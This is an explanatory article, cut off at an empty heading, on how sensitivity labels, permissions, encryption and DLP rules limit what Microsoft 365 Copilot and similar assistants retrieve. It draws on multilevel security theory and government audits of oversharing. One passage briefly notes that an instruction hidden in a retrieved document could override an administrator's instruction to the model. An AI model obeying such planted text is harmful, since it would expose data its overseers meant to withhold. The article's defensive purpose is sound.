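# Sensitivity Labels as Boundaries for AI Assistants

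## Labels, permissions and how an assistant finds documents

A sensitivity label is a tag on a document or email that shows how sensitive it is, such as Public, Internal, Confidential or Highly Confidential. Organisations use these labels to guide staff and to trigger protections such as encryption. Labels have gained another use now that many employers provide an AI assistant that searches the organisation's own files. The best documented is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks a question, the assistant looks for relevant passages in the emails and files that the employee can open, and passes them to a language model, which writes the reply. Administrators who want to keep some of that material from the assistant need a way to mark it, and labels are an obvious choice.

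Suppose an analyst helped the finance department with a project and joined the project's group. The project ended, but nobody removed her from the group, which still has access to a document library where finance now keeps the board papers, labelled Highly Confidential. She has never opened the library and doesn't know what it contains. She then asks the assistant how the company did last quarter.

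Nobody here has attacked anything or broken a rule. Whether figures from the board papers appear in her answer depends on how the company set up its software and which of several quite different settings it relied on.

### What a label does, and what it leaves undone

Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels*, an undated guide for administrators, compares a label to a stamp. Each organisation defines its own labels. The software stores the label in clear text in the item's metadata (descriptive data kept with the content), so the label stays with the file when someone moves it, and other companies' programs can read it. An item can have only one label from each organisation.

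Administrators arrange the labels from least to most restrictive, and each label's position in the list gives it a priority number. In one of Microsoft's examples, Public is number 1 and Confidential is number 3. Software can use this order to compare two labels, for instance to recognise that a change from Confidential to Public lowers the label. Microsoft reports from real deployments that labels become noticeably less effective once users face more than five main labels, or more than five sublabels under any one of them.

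A document can get its label in several ways. The author may pick it from a menu. A default setting may give every new document the same label until someone changes it. An automatic classifier may apply a label, or only recommend one to the user, when the contents match a condition that the administrator has defined. An organisation can also make labels compulsory, so that staff cannot save a file or send an email without one. Microsoft warns that both compulsory and default labels can lead to inaccurate labelling if users have no training. Administrators can also label a whole site in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared files. That label governs matters such as privacy and external sharing but does not carry over to the files inside, so a finance department's site labelled Highly Confidential may be full of unlabelled files.

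A label may not protect a document on its own. Microsoft lets administrators publish labels with no protection settings. These labels only show users how a document is classified and give the organisation reports on how much material it holds in each class. Adding a watermark, encrypting the file or withholding it from an assistant requires a program that checks the label and acts on it. If the analyst's company has not set up a rule that does this, the "Highly Confidential" label on the board papers does not affect the assistant's search.

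Labels are easy to confuse with permissions, which are rules about who may open an item and are normally set on the place where the item is stored. The two can conflict. The board papers, for example, have the most sensitive label, but their permissions admit an analyst who has no work reason to see them. Changing a plain label doesn't change who is in the project group.

Encryption, a third mechanism alongside labels and permissions, makes a file unreadable to anyone the organisation's encryption service does not authorise, and it still applies after the file leaves the library. Library permissions usually don't apply to a downloaded copy, though Microsoft offers a setting that extends them. A label can turn on encryption, and the administrator can then set usage rights that, for example, let someone read a file but not copy text from it. Many labels do not turn on encryption, so a labelled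 file is not necessarily encrypted.

### From the analyst's question to the answer

Before anyone asks the assistant a question, Microsoft builds a search index of the text files in an organisation's SharePoint sites. Besides words, the index holds vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. A search for "last quarter" can therefore find a page headed "Q3 results". The index covers the whole organisation, and Microsoft adds new documents daily from sites that two or more people can open, so the index includes the board papers.

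A rule at this stage can keep material out of the index. Microsoft allows administrators to exclude a SharePoint site, but suggests they consider this only for sensitive data such as payroll, personnel or financial information. Excluding a site also removes it from ordinary search for everybody, so the directors could no longer search for their own papers.

The next step is retrieval, in which the assistant searches for passages relevant to the request. It searches under the analyst's identity. Although the index spans the organisation, Microsoft states that Copilot reaches only data that the signed-in user has permission to open. If the analyst had never joined the project group, the search would not have returned the board papers, whatever their label. Because she did join, her permission is valid and she passes this check.

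A label rule would add a second condition, so that the user must have permission to open the item and the item must not have a label on the excluded list. In Microsoft's products, an administrator can write this condition as a data loss prevention (DLP) rule, which blocks or reports an action when content has a given label or matches a given pattern. Search software commonly filters on metadata. Microsoft lists sensitivity labels among the properties its search can filter on, and its retrieval interface for outside developers, which uses the same index as Copilot, accepts filters on metadata fields.

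A search usually finds more passages than the model can use, so the software ranks them. Microsoft's ranking combines keyword matches and similarity of meaning with signals about the user and the user's close colleagues. We can only guess how high the board papers would rank, but a document written to summarise the quarter is about as good a match for the analyst's question as the company has. Until now the papers had some protection because she did not know where to look, and a good ranking removes it. A rule can keep forbidden items from reaching the model by removing them before the ranking (a pre-filter) or after it (a post-filter).

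The software then fills the context, the text given to the model when it writes, with the analyst's question and the passages kept after ranking. Microsoft calls this connection of a reply to real information "grounding". Besides work data, the information can come from web pages and from any files or text that the user attaches to the prompt. If the analyst had found a board paper and attached it herself, its text would have reached the context without a search, and a rule that operated only on search results would have missed it. A check on everything about to enter the context covers both search results and attachments.

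This is the last point at which a rule can keep the text from the model. A check that does so, here or earlier, is *prevention*. Any check after the model has received the text is *after-the-fact blocking*, whether it redacts the answer, withholds it, sends an alert or leaves a record for an auditor.

Once the context is complete, the model writes its answer. According to Microsoft, Copilot then runs responsible AI checks and security, compliance and privacy reviews on the answer before displaying it. A rule at this point could delete the quarter's figures from the draft or withhold the whole reply. Such a rule is harder to apply than one at the search step, which only needs to compare a tag with a list. The model may have rounded the board's numbers or put them in a sentence unlike any in the papers, and there is no tag left to compare unless the software has tracked where each passage came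 from.

The same stage of processing includes further calls for the organisation's data, so retrieval can continue after the model first responds. A preventive rule therefore has to apply to every call.

The reply reaches the analyst with citations that she can follow to the source files. Copilot Chat also displays labels for the data it returns and shows the highest-priority one for the response. She would see "Highly Confidential" beside the figures, which may well make her careful about forwarding them, but by then she has read them. A rule that removed the link to the board paper would be a poor remedy if the figures stayed in the text, because she would have the confidential numbers without the link showing that they came from a confidential source.

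The last step is logging. Copilot keeps the exchange in the analyst's chat history, where she can reread or delete it, so there is now a copy of the board's figures outside the library. Audit logs separately record which items Copilot accessed and what labels they carried, and Microsoft notes that the software coordinating the process logs the interaction for audits and legal searches. A rule can raise an alert when a Highly Confidential item appears in those records. The alert comes too late to protect the board's figures, but it may be how the company learns that an old project group has access to its most sensitive library. A company that never looks at these records might not find out.

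### Where the idea came from

Control by label comes from military computing in the early 1970s, when one machine might hold both secret and unclassified files and serve people cleared for different levels. This arrangement is called multilevel security. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), written at MITRE, an American research organisation, gave a mathematical account of what it would mean for such a machine to be secure.

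Their model has subjects, which are running programs that act for users, and objects, such as files. Each subject has a clearance level and a set of need-to-know categories. Each object has a classification level and a set of categories of its own. A subject S may have access to an object O only if

f₁(S) ≥ f₂(O) and f₃(S) ⊇ f₄(O),

that is, only if the subject's clearance is at least as high as the object's classification, and the subject's categories include all of the object's. Any state of the machine in which some current access breaks either condition counts as a compromise. Bell and LaPadula then proved a simple theorem. If the machine starts in a secure state, if clearances and classifications stay fixed, and if every newly granted access meets the two conditions, then the machine is secure in every later state. The proof goes step by step: old accesses still meet the conditions because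 no level has changed, and new ones meet them by assumption.

The theorem holds whatever the table of ordinary permissions contains, a guarantee the finance department lacks. On a machine of this type, an analyst without clearance for the board papers could not have opened them through a forgotten group membership.

Reading was only half of the problem. The 1973 report already noted that a program with the right to add text to a file might add something more highly classified than the file itself, where people with a lower clearance could then read it. Later versions of the model added a rule against this. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, sets out the pair in the form now usual, with λ for the security label of a subject s or an object o:

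- No reading up (the simple security property): s can read o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o).
- No writing down (the *-property, pronounced "star property"): s can write o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o).

Suppose an assistant worked under these rules. It could not read the board papers when acting for an analyst cleared to Confidential. It could read them when acting for the finance director at the Highly Confidential level, but it could not put a summary of them in a staff newsletter labelled Internal. Both rules use "only if", so they add to ordinary permissions. A director with the highest clearance still needs permission to open the library.

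Sandhu explains that the second rule applies to programs and not to people. An organisation trusts an officer with a Secret clearance to leave secrets out of an unclassified memo. It does not extend that trust to the officer's text editor, which may contain hidden code that copies whatever the officer opens. To write the memo, the officer must therefore log in at the unclassified level, where the editor cannot read any secrets. An AI assistant is a program in this sense. It acts for a user, reads widely and writes in places where others may look. It needs no hidden code to copy a sentence from one document into another, because people use it to do that.

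Sandhu also shows why permissions alone could not protect information. Tom has a file called PRIVATE, which he lets Dick read but not Harry. Dick copies the contents into a new file, which he owns, so he can let Harry read it. Tom's permissions on the original haven't changed, but they no longer keep its contents from Harry. Such controls are called *discretionary* because the owner of an item decides who may use it. The US National Computer Security Center's *Glossary of Computer Security Terms* (1988) includes this weakness in its definition of discretionary controls, under which someone with access can pass it on, perhaps indirectly. Under *mandatory* access control, the system compares labels, and no user can waive the result. If PRIVATE is Secret and Harry has no clearance, Dick's copy will either be Secret too or contain nothing from the original, so Harry can't read the contents of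 PRIVATE in either case.

Mandatory control has a limit that also applies in offices. Sandhu points out that the labels do not stop Harry if he too has a Secret clearance. They only separate one class from another, so an organisation still needs permissions, or the need-to-know categories of the military scheme, to give two colleagues with the same clearance access to different documents.

### How office labels differ

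Office labels borrow the ordered classes from this tradition but leave out much of the rest. The largest omission is the clearance. Microsoft's guide describes labels for documents, emails and sites but no matching level for people, so there is usually no λ(s) to compare with λ(o). When a label does control who may open a file, it uses encryption settings that name particular users and groups. A rule that withholds Highly Confidential items from the assistant in effect gives it a lower clearance than some of its users. For example, the finance director can read board papers that the director's AI assistant cannot.

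In the model Sandhu describes, only a security officer may change a label, apart from some carefully limited exceptions. In an office, the author often chooses the label and may later replace it. By default, Microsoft's software asks a user who removes or lowers a label on a file or email to type a justification, which administrators can read afterwards. In the Office programs, this prompt appears once per session. The prompt discourages careless changes but does not stop a user who is willing to type a reason.

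In a second version of their theorem, Bell and LaPadula allowed an object's classification to fall while the machine was running, and proved that the machine remained secure. The proof is correct, but its security condition compares current labels, so lowering a file's label can only make the condition easier to meet. The theorem guarantees that the machine obeys the labels, but someone still has to judge whether a label fits the contents. In the military setting, an official had the duty to make that judgement. In an office, it may fall to an employee hurrying to finish a document for the board. A company can therefore make the label check mandatory while leaving the choice of label to an employee's discretion.

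Security specialists and vendors disagree about where the assistant's boundary should lie. Some hold that the assistant should never receive an item with a restricted label, even when the user is entitled to open it. Others see the old project group as the fault, and argue that an organisation that corrects its permissions also corrects what the assistant can find. People who doubt that labels or permissions will ever be accurate enough would have software inspect the text of files, prompts and answers. A fourth group would let the assistant read restricted material as long as the label follows the information into whatever the assistant writes and a check takes place before that information leaves. They disagree about whether a check must come before the model reads the material, whether the controls work in the products that companies actually run, how complete labels are, and how to handle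 unlabelled items.

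## The case for excluding labelled items before the assistant reads them

People who would exclude labelled items argue that a finance director's permission to read the board papers doesn't automatically allow the director's AI assistant to process them. File-protection software made the same distinction long before AI assistants arrived. Microsoft defines VIEW as the right to read an item and EXTRACT as a separate right to take content out of it, for instance by copying or summarising. An organisation can therefore let someone read a document without letting that person, or a program acting for them, extract its content.

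Unlike a human reader, an assistant puts parts of a document's text into new replies. This can move sensitive information without anyone exporting a file or sending one outside the company. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Purview*, a German article about Microsoft's suite of data protection tools, argues that the main issue for an organisation is therefore often the conditions under which a user may process information or pass it on, rather than whether the user has technical access to it.

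When Microsoft announced a rule for excluding labelled files from Copilot, Ma (2024), in *Simplify & scale data protection in the era of AI*, gave examples of material that employees are allowed to read but the company may not want summarised. Some legal documents depend on exact wording, and an AI summary of one could give improper guidance. "Internal only" documents may contain text that staff should not paste into an email to an outsider, which is easier once an assistant has extracted it. The legal example has little to do with secrecy, since a summary could mislead even a lawyer who has every right to read the contract.

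A label rule is also more predictable than an instruction to the model. The rule compares a tag with a list, so it gives the same result however the user words the request, and an administrator can work out that result in advance. If the administrator instead tells the model to keep board figures out of its answers, the model has to recognise the figures as confidential every time, and a cleverly worded request or an instruction hidden in a retrieved document might override the administrator's instruction. Designers of military systems used similar reasoning when they trusted officers with secrets but did not trust the text editors those officers used.

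Excluding labelled items hinders people with good reasons to use them. A finance director, for example, can't have a 60-page board paper summarised before a meeting. An administrator can reduce this problem by limiting the rule to certain users. In another of Ma's examples, a company stops Copilot from summarising merger documents for anyone outside its merger group. This partly supplies the clearance that office labels lack, because members of the group in effect have one and other employees don't. But the rule then depends on an accurate membership list, and an inaccurate one let the analyst into the board's library.

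### Four mechanisms in Microsoft 365

Microsoft 365 has four mechanisms that an organisation can use, through labels, to withhold content from Copilot. They differ in where the check takes place and in how much else they switch off. This is how they worked in 2026:

| Mechanism | Who checks, and when | What Copilot can still show | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption that grants VIEW but not EXTRACT | Copilot checks the user's rights when it finds the item or the user opens it | A link to the item | Copilot on that item, and copying text by hand |
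| Double Key Encryption | Nobody needs to check a stored file, because Microsoft lacks one of the keys. Office programs withhold an open one | Nothing | Copilot, text search, viewing in a browser, co-authoring, searches for legal evidence, malware checks on attachments |
| DLP rule on the Copilot location | Microsoft's software compares the label with the rule when Copilot tries to use the item | Often a citation, and a notice that a policy withheld content | Copilot on that item, for every user the rule covers |
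| BlockContentAnalysisServices label setting | The Office program reads the label while the file is open and does not send the text for analysis | The file in search results | Copilot in the open file, and features such as translation and slide design |

### Encryption that lets people read but not copy

According to Microsoft's guidance as of April 2026, the default permission level for an encrypting label is Editor, which includes EXTRACT. If a company encrypts its board papers at that level, the encryption does not stop Copilot from reading them for the people the label admits. To stop it, the administrator has to choose a set of rights without EXTRACT.

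Copilot can use the text of an encrypted item only if the user has both VIEW and EXTRACT rights. In June 2026, Microsoft applied the same test to Copilot Cowork, a version of the assistant that carries out long tasks across several programs. If the user has only VIEW, Copilot won't summarise the item but can link to it so the user can open and read it. While the item is open, the user cannot use Copilot in that program.

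The label's effect on the analyst depends on who gets rights under it. If only the directors do, she can't read the papers, even though she has access to the library. If all staff get VIEW without EXTRACT, her question about last quarter produces at most a link, and she has to open the paper to learn the figures. If the directors also have only VIEW, the finance director can't get a summary or copy a table into a presentation. EXTRACT covers copying by people as well as by assistants, so withholding it to restrict the assistant also stops people from copying.

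Whoever applies the encryption keeps EXTRACT, whatever the label grants to others, because that person becomes the item's Rights Management owner and an owner has every usage right. *Azure Rights Management*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government intelligence and cyber security agency, also explains that the account applying such a label receives full control. Copilot can therefore still summarise the board papers for a member of the finance team who labelled them, or an appendix for the analyst if she labelled it herself during the project. It can also summarise an item for anyone to whom the label grants full control.

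Some labels let the author choose the permissions, which makes the effect on Copilot harder to predict. In Outlook, Do Not Forward leaves out EXTRACT, while Encrypt-Only includes it. In an older dialog box in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, Change includes EXTRACT, but Read leaves it out unless the author selects a further option. In the newer version, only the Editor and Owner levels include it. An author who picks Read to stop colleagues from editing a paper may not realise that this also stops Copilot from summarising it for those colleagues.

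The author is also unlikely to notice. According to Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators, Copilot works normally for the person who set the permissions, because that person has every usage right, but it may not work for the intended readers. Even when the user has EXTRACT, Copilot normally can't reach a SharePoint file with permissions chosen by its author. It can if the user has opened the file or points to it by typing a slash in the prompt, or if the label is a default that extends SharePoint's permissions to downloaded copies. If the company secretary had set permissions on each board paper this way, the analyst's general question about the quarter would not have drawn on their text.

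The usage rights also have to be on the file when Copilot searches it. SharePoint has an older library setting that stops people from copying text, but it adds usage rights only when someone downloads a file, so it doesn't affect the stored copy that Copilot searches. For that copy, Microsoft advises using a label that encrypts the file without granting the EXTRACT usage right.

### Keeping one key from Microsoft

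Encrypting a file does not by itself hide it from Microsoft's services. An organisation can even supply its own root key for Microsoft's encryption service, and Copilot can still return the content to users who have the necessary rights. Double Key Encryption (DKE) is different because it needs two keys, and the organisation keeps one of them on a service that it controls. Microsoft's *What is Double Key Encryption (DKE)?* describes the process, which a label sets in motion. When an author protects a board paper in Word:

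1. Word confirms who the author is and downloads the organisation's encryption policies.
2. It fetches a public key from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and keeps it for 30 days by default.
3. It requests another public key from the organisation's own service.
4. It uses the organisation's key to encrypt the part of the file's metadata that controls access to the content.
5. It encrypts the same metadata again with the Azure key.

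A reader needs access to both keys to open the paper. Microsoft's services don't have the organisation's key, so they cannot read the stored file, add its text to an index or pass it to Copilot. For a stored file, the protection doesn't depend on Copilot following a rule. The analyst's question would not return the board papers, even as a link.

The organisation's key protects a stored board paper, but Word needs readable text to display the paper when a director opens it. The organisation then relies on the director's version of Word not to send that text elsewhere. Current versions of Office don't send it, and the user can't use Copilot while the file is open. In older versions, Microsoft's services could reach an open DKE file unless an administrator had switched off the features that analyse content. Microsoft announced the change in June 2024.

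With DKE, the directors could not read the papers in a browser or edit them together online, and would need Microsoft's desktop programs on Windows. Lawyers could not search the text of the papers, and the mail system could not inspect them for malware when someone attached them to an email. Microsoft suggests DKE only for the most sensitive material, which makes up about 5% of the data in its illustration of a typical organisation. Another 15% is sensitive and 80% is not. Board papers could well belong in that 5%, but a company that put DKE on everything labelled Confidential would lose many of the Microsoft features it pays for.

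### A DLP rule written for Copilot

Withholding the EXTRACT right also stops people from copying, and DKE blocks access by most of Microsoft's online services. A label-based DLP rule fits the argument for exclusion better because it restricts the assistant but lets people read, copy and edit as before.

The administrator creates a custom policy in Purview and chooses Copilot as its location, which turns off all other locations for that policy. The policy's rule prevents Copilot from processing any item that has one of the chosen labels. In an example from Microsoft's documentation as of April 2026, a fictional company called Contoso excludes everything labelled Highly Confidential or Personal. A change to the policy can take up to four hours to reach users.

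When the analyst asks about last quarter, the board papers pass the permission check. The software then checks their label against the rule and, because Highly Confidential is on the list, keeps their text out of the answer. Microsoft states that Copilot does not access the content of an excluded item, so this is a form of prevention. If the analyst opens a board paper in Word, Excel or PowerPoint, the program disables its Copilot functions, except some that don't refer to the file's content or don't use a language model.

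Microsoft also states that excluded items can still appear in a reply's citations. This is convenient for the finance director, who can follow the link and read the paper. But it could make matters worse for the analyst. Her permission is valid, so the link would open, and Copilot would have led her to a library she didn't know about, containing the figures it had left out of its answer.

In an early test, by contrast, blocked files left no visible trace. In March 2025, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* described an experiment with three documents about cryptocurrency rules in Iceland, a subject chosen because the test organisation was unlikely to have other files on it. Each document mentioned an invented regulation, to give Copilot an easy target. Copilot found all three when the rule did not cover their labels. After the tester gave two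 of them labels that the rule covered, Copilot found only the third. The site did not present this as a full test, and three files in a preview version cannot settle how the finished product behaves, but the result suggests that whether a user sees a citation may depend on the version or the type of request.

Since July 2026, according to Microsoft, Copilot has displayed a standard message when a DLP policy withholds content, so that users don't mistake the restriction for a fault. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) shows an example in which Copilot Chat explains that it left out some relevant content because of the organisation's policy. Administrators can add a link to their own guidance. The message helps a director understand why a summary is so thin. The analyst can also learn from it that her company has relevant material about last quarter that Copilot won't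 use, though not what it contains.

The rule does not cover some items, such as calendar invitations and emails sent before 2025, and DLP does not scan the contents of files that users upload with a prompt. Microsoft also offers DLP rules that scan the text of a prompt for sensitive patterns such as card numbers, but those rules do not check labels.

### From preview to local files

When Microsoft announced the preview of the label-based rule on 19 November 2024, the rule covered only Office files and PDFs in SharePoint, and only in Copilot's chat. Microsoft expected to finish rolling out the preview by mid-December. The rule did not yet produce alerts or incident reports and had no simulation mode, so administrators had little way of knowing when it had blocked a file.

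The rule spread to more programs and more kinds of content in 2025:

- **Chat.** Microsoft scheduled general availability for late June to late July and added alerts and simulation. The rule stayed off until an administrator created one.
- **Word, Excel and PowerPoint.** Microsoft's *Restrict Copilot in Office from processing labeled content* (2025) set a preview for mid-May and general availability on the same schedule as chat.
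- **Email.** Microsoft planned a preview in June and general availability from late August to late September, for emails sent on or after 1 January 2025. Existing policies extended to email automatically.

The rollouts planned for those dates are complete. By April 2026, Microsoft's documentation described the rule as generally available for labelled files and emails, and listed Copilot Chat and the three Office programs among the places where it worked.

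Files outside Microsoft's cloud took longer to cover because of how the software looked up labels. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) explains that a service called AugLoop used a file's SharePoint or OneDrive address to request its label from Microsoft's cloud. A board paper saved on a director's laptop had no such address, so AugLoop could not get its label, even though the label was stored in the file. Microsoft changed the Office programs to read the label themselves and pass it to AugLoop, wherever the file is saved.

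Microsoft first planned to begin that rollout in late March 2026 and finish in late April. It later postponed the start to mid-April and the finish to May, then moved the finish to the end of June. By 17 July 2026, its public roadmap listed the extension as launched. The rule therefore now covers Word, Excel and PowerPoint files stored on a laptop or anywhere else those programs can open them. Organisations with an existing rule did not need to change it.

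In November 2026, Hoitingh (2026), in *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview*, reported that the rule had also come to cover Copilot Cowork. It is less clear whether another addition, which lets a company hand control of the rule to administrators of a single region or department, is generally available. Hoitingh listed it as available that month, but on 1 December Hoitingh (2026), in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026*, described it as still in preview and advised companies to design their delegation now but wait to switch it on.

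### A setting that stops Office from sending the text

The BlockContentAnalysisServices setting is older than the DLP rule and was not made only for Copilot. Microsoft introduced it in June 2024 as a privacy control for "connected experiences", the Office features that send a document's content to Microsoft's servers for analysis. It is off by default, and an administrator can turn it on for a label only through PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) notes that the setting doesn't appear in Purview's ordinary menus.

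The check happens on the user's device. When a director opens a board paper, Word reads the label, finds the setting and doesn't send the text to the analysis services. Copilot in Word therefore doesn't receive the text it needs.

The setting's effect on a file that nobody has opened is less clear. Office 365 for IT Pros reports that Copilot can still find such a file, because the index includes it, but cannot extract its content. Its evidence is that automatic summaries stop working and the Copilot option is disabled for these files. Microsoft's own notices cover only what the Office programs send. The analyst never opened a board paper, and neither the missing summaries nor the disabled option shows what a chat search does with text already in the index. A company that wants to protect its board papers from such a question should not rely on this setting alone.

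The setting also disables features unrelated to Copilot. Microsoft's *Connected experiences in Office* lists translation, PowerPoint's slide designer and automatic image descriptions among the features that stop working on Windows. The list also includes two safeguards, one that applies or recommends a sensitivity label based on a document's content and one that warns users who are about to break a DLP rule. A director could therefore add customers' bank details to a protected file without getting a warning from Word.

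Microsoft announced in *Use sensitivity labels to block all connected experiences that analyze content* (2026) that the setting, which had blocked only some of the features that analyse content, would block all of them in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Worldwide rollout was due to finish by late July. By 6 October, Microsoft's roadmap listed the change as launched but still gave its release stage as preview, so administrators should test it before they assume every user has it.

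### Where other makers put the check

As of 2025, Google Workspace and its assistant, Gemini, had controls much like Microsoft's. An administrator can write a DLP rule for Google Drive that disables downloading, printing and copying for files with a given label. Gemini does not draw on a file for a user who is under that restriction. The label therefore limits Gemini indirectly, by removing the user's right to copy, much as a Microsoft label does when it withholds EXTRACT. Google also offers client-side encryption, in which the user's browser encrypts a file before it reaches Google, using keys from a service that Google does not control. Gemini can't read such a file for the same reason that Copilot can't read a stored file protected by DKE.

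Databases can apply the check to individual rows. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, has had row-level security since 2016. An administrator writes a policy that sets a condition for a table's rows, for example that a row's label must not rank above the user's clearance. The database adds this condition to every query and tests it before the user's own conditions, with a narrow exception for functions marked as safe. If the administrator turns on row security for a table but writes no policy, ordinary users get no rows.

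Oracle Label Security, an option for Oracle's commercial database, is closer still to the military model. It labels users as well as rows, and to read a row, a user must meet Bell and LaPadula's two conditions, with compartments in place of need-to-know categories. Oracle adds groups, and if a row has any, the user must also belong to at least one of them or to a group above it.

Suppose the company also kept its quarterly figures in such a database, with the unpublished ones labelled Highly Confidential. An analyst cleared only to Confidential who asked an assistant about last quarter would get an answer based on the rows she may see, with no link to the others. But the database checks the account that sends the query, and many applications connect through a single shared account. If the assistant used a shared account cleared for everything, the database would return the unpublished figures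 whatever the analyst's clearance. PostgreSQL also exempts a table's owner from its row policies by default, so an assistant that connected as the owner would skip the check.

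## The case for fixing permissions first

A label rule can keep the board papers out of the analyst's Copilot answers, but it leaves her in the old project group, so she can still open the library, find the papers with an ordinary search or follow a citation to them. People who would fix permissions first see her group membership as the problem. If the company removes her from the group, she can't open the papers by any route, and they no longer appear in her search results, Copilot answers or citations.

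Copilot searches SharePoint with the signed-in user's permissions, so it normally finds only content that user could already open. Microsoft's *Manage SharePoint permissions to prevent oversharing of data* adds that this can include broadly shared files the user doesn't know about, so people may think the assistant exposed a file when the sharing settings did. The claim that most exposure happens this way is inferred from the product's design, not from a count of incidents.

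Permissions also cover every file in SharePoint from the moment someone saves it, normally inherited from its library, whereas many files have no label. Even when a file has a label, the assistant may not be able to use it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI* reports that during the Australian government's 2024 trial of Copilot, some labels did not work with Copilot because they came from Janusseal, another company's product. Microsoft told the agency that this was a labelling issue, not a security one, and that Copilot had a built-in safeguard.

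### How oversharing arises

Oversharing means permissions let more people open an item than its owner intended or remembers. Microsoft describes users who save critical files in widely accessible places, share with large groups instead of named people, or upload files without checking the permissions. Company-wide links also cause oversharing, because a link sent to two colleagues works for anyone in the company who obtains it.

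The board papers inherited their library's permissions, which still gave access to the analyst's old project group. Someone in finance would have had to check that group's membership to notice the problem, and finance might not manage the group.

Such errors can go unnoticed for years because few people browse libraries they have no reason to visit, but they matter once people can find the files through search. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025) describes an earlier upheaval over Delve, a Microsoft program that brought sensitive documents to people's attention. The article attributes the problem to careless permissions, usually for a whole site, and describes Copilot as even better than Delve at finding and reusing documents.

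### What auditors have found

The most detailed independent evidence comes from two US government watchdogs. VA OIG's *Improper Sharing of Sensitive Information on Cloud-Based Collaborative Applications* (2025) examined the Department of Veterans Affairs after a medical centre employee complained in November 2023 that anyone who searched the internal network for a colleague could find documents containing personal information.

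The reviewers repeated the search with the same access as any other employee and got the same result. They then searched from their own accounts and found more, including patients' names with their scheduled procedures, notes from job interviews and complete bank account details. Most of the people who could open this material had no business need for it. Except at the site of the complaint, the facilities and programmes responsible did not know about the exposure until the reviewers told them.

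VA OIG did not count the exposed files or search exhaustively, so its review shows that the problem existed in two systems but not how common it was. The review does help explain why nobody had fixed the problem. One of the systems had over 200,000 SharePoint sites and more than 142,000 administrators in July 2024, and an official said there were too few staff to police them all. At one facility, an administrator was unable to monitor roughly 800 SharePoint pages. Privacy officers told the reviewers they did not check SharePoint permissions.

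The other watchdog, TIGTA, audited the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Its *SharePoint Online Access and Security Controls Need Improvement* (2026) covered 18,353 sites. About 52% of them depended on audit logs to show who had given access to whom, but the IRS did not turn those logs on until October 2024. As a result, administrators could not carry out the access reviews the IRS required twice a year for nearly three years. For another 47% of sites, no one had reported how access was controlled.

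TIGTA's auditors chose 20 sites to examine more closely and tested user access on three of them. Those three had 479 authorised users, and the IRS could not produce a justification for 415 of them (87%), so nobody could tell whether those people needed access. The auditors selected the sites by judgement, not at random, so the 87% does not apply to the agency as a whole.

Seven of the 20 sites held personal or tax information that did not belong there, including one with nearly 2,000 tax return files. That information also lacked the correct sensitivity label, so a rule based on labels could have missed it. However, the same audit weakens the argument that permissions are better because every item has them. All 18,353 sites had permissions, but for most of them the agency had no good record of whether the permissions were right.

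Both audits examined SharePoint itself. The independent evidence about an assistant comes from the Australian trial, which also supports fixing permissions first. Copilot let some participants reach documents they should not have had permission to open, largely because their organisations had not secured the material before adopting Copilot. One agency's representative called this a governance problem, not a Copilot problem. The Digital Transformation Agency relied on interviews and participants' reports, and did not say how many incidents there were.

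Vendors' figures on oversharing are hard to interpret. In a survey by ShareGate, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, 29% of more than 850 IT and security leaders said that AI tools had surfaced sensitive internal data they should not have been able to reach. Another 8% did not know, according to HRD's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data*. These answers rely on managers' recollections, and an incident could involve one file or thousands. Help Net Security's *GenAI is exposing sensitive data at scale* reports a vendor's finding that Copilot accessed an average of nearly three million sensitive records per organisation in the first half of 2025. That average is weak evidence of oversharing because it would include legitimate access, such as a payroll officer's use of payroll records.

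### Hiding a site while someone repairs it

Repairing permissions is slow. TIGTA's 2016 audit *Information Technology* recommended that the IRS make its SharePoint site owners manage user permissions better, ten years before the audit that found 415 users without a justification. A company that wants to use Copilot this year may not be willing to wait.

Software can speed up the search for errors. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* describes scans for sites shared with the entire organisation and for documents labelled Confidential that a large distribution group can open. The second scan would flag the analyst's library if the project group were large enough. Someone who knows the work still has to decide who should stay in the group.

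In the meantime, Microsoft offers two ways to limit what Copilot finds. The broader one, Restricted SharePoint Search, confines Copilot and organisation-wide search to a list of up to 100 approved sites. Users can still find files they have viewed, created or edited, files that colleagues shared with them directly, and content from sites they often visit. Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* presents the setting as a way to gain time to review permissions.

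Restricted Content Discovery works the other way round. The administrator picks out risky sites and leaves the rest searchable. According to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, as of May 2026, turning it on for the board's library would have these effects:

- **Copilot and organisation-wide search** stop returning the library's files. The analyst's question about last quarter would produce neither the figures nor a link.
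- **Permissions** stay as they were. She could still open a board paper if a colleague sent her the address, and so could the directors.
- **Search inside the site** still works, so a director can go to the library and look for a paper there.
- **An open document** is outside the restriction. If a director opens a board paper in Word and asks for a summary, Copilot can still write one.
- **The search index** keeps the files, so lawyers can search them for evidence and automatic labelling continues.

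The setting doesn't work on OneDrive, where employees keep their own files. On a site with more than 500,000 items, it can take over a week to take full effect. Microsoft warns against using it widely, because Copilot gives less accurate and less complete answers when it has less material to search.

Until the summer of 2026, Copilot could still find a file on a restricted site if the user had recently viewed, edited or shared it. Microsoft (2026) announced on 14 July that it would end this exception and remove the Copilot buttons from restricted sites, with a worldwide rollout in late July. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) reported on 5 August that deployment was under way, and expected no dramatic effect. The analyst had never opened a board paper, so the old exception did not let Copilot find one for her. The directors notice the change more,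 since Copilot's chat no longer finds the papers they worked on last week.

### When several people read the answer

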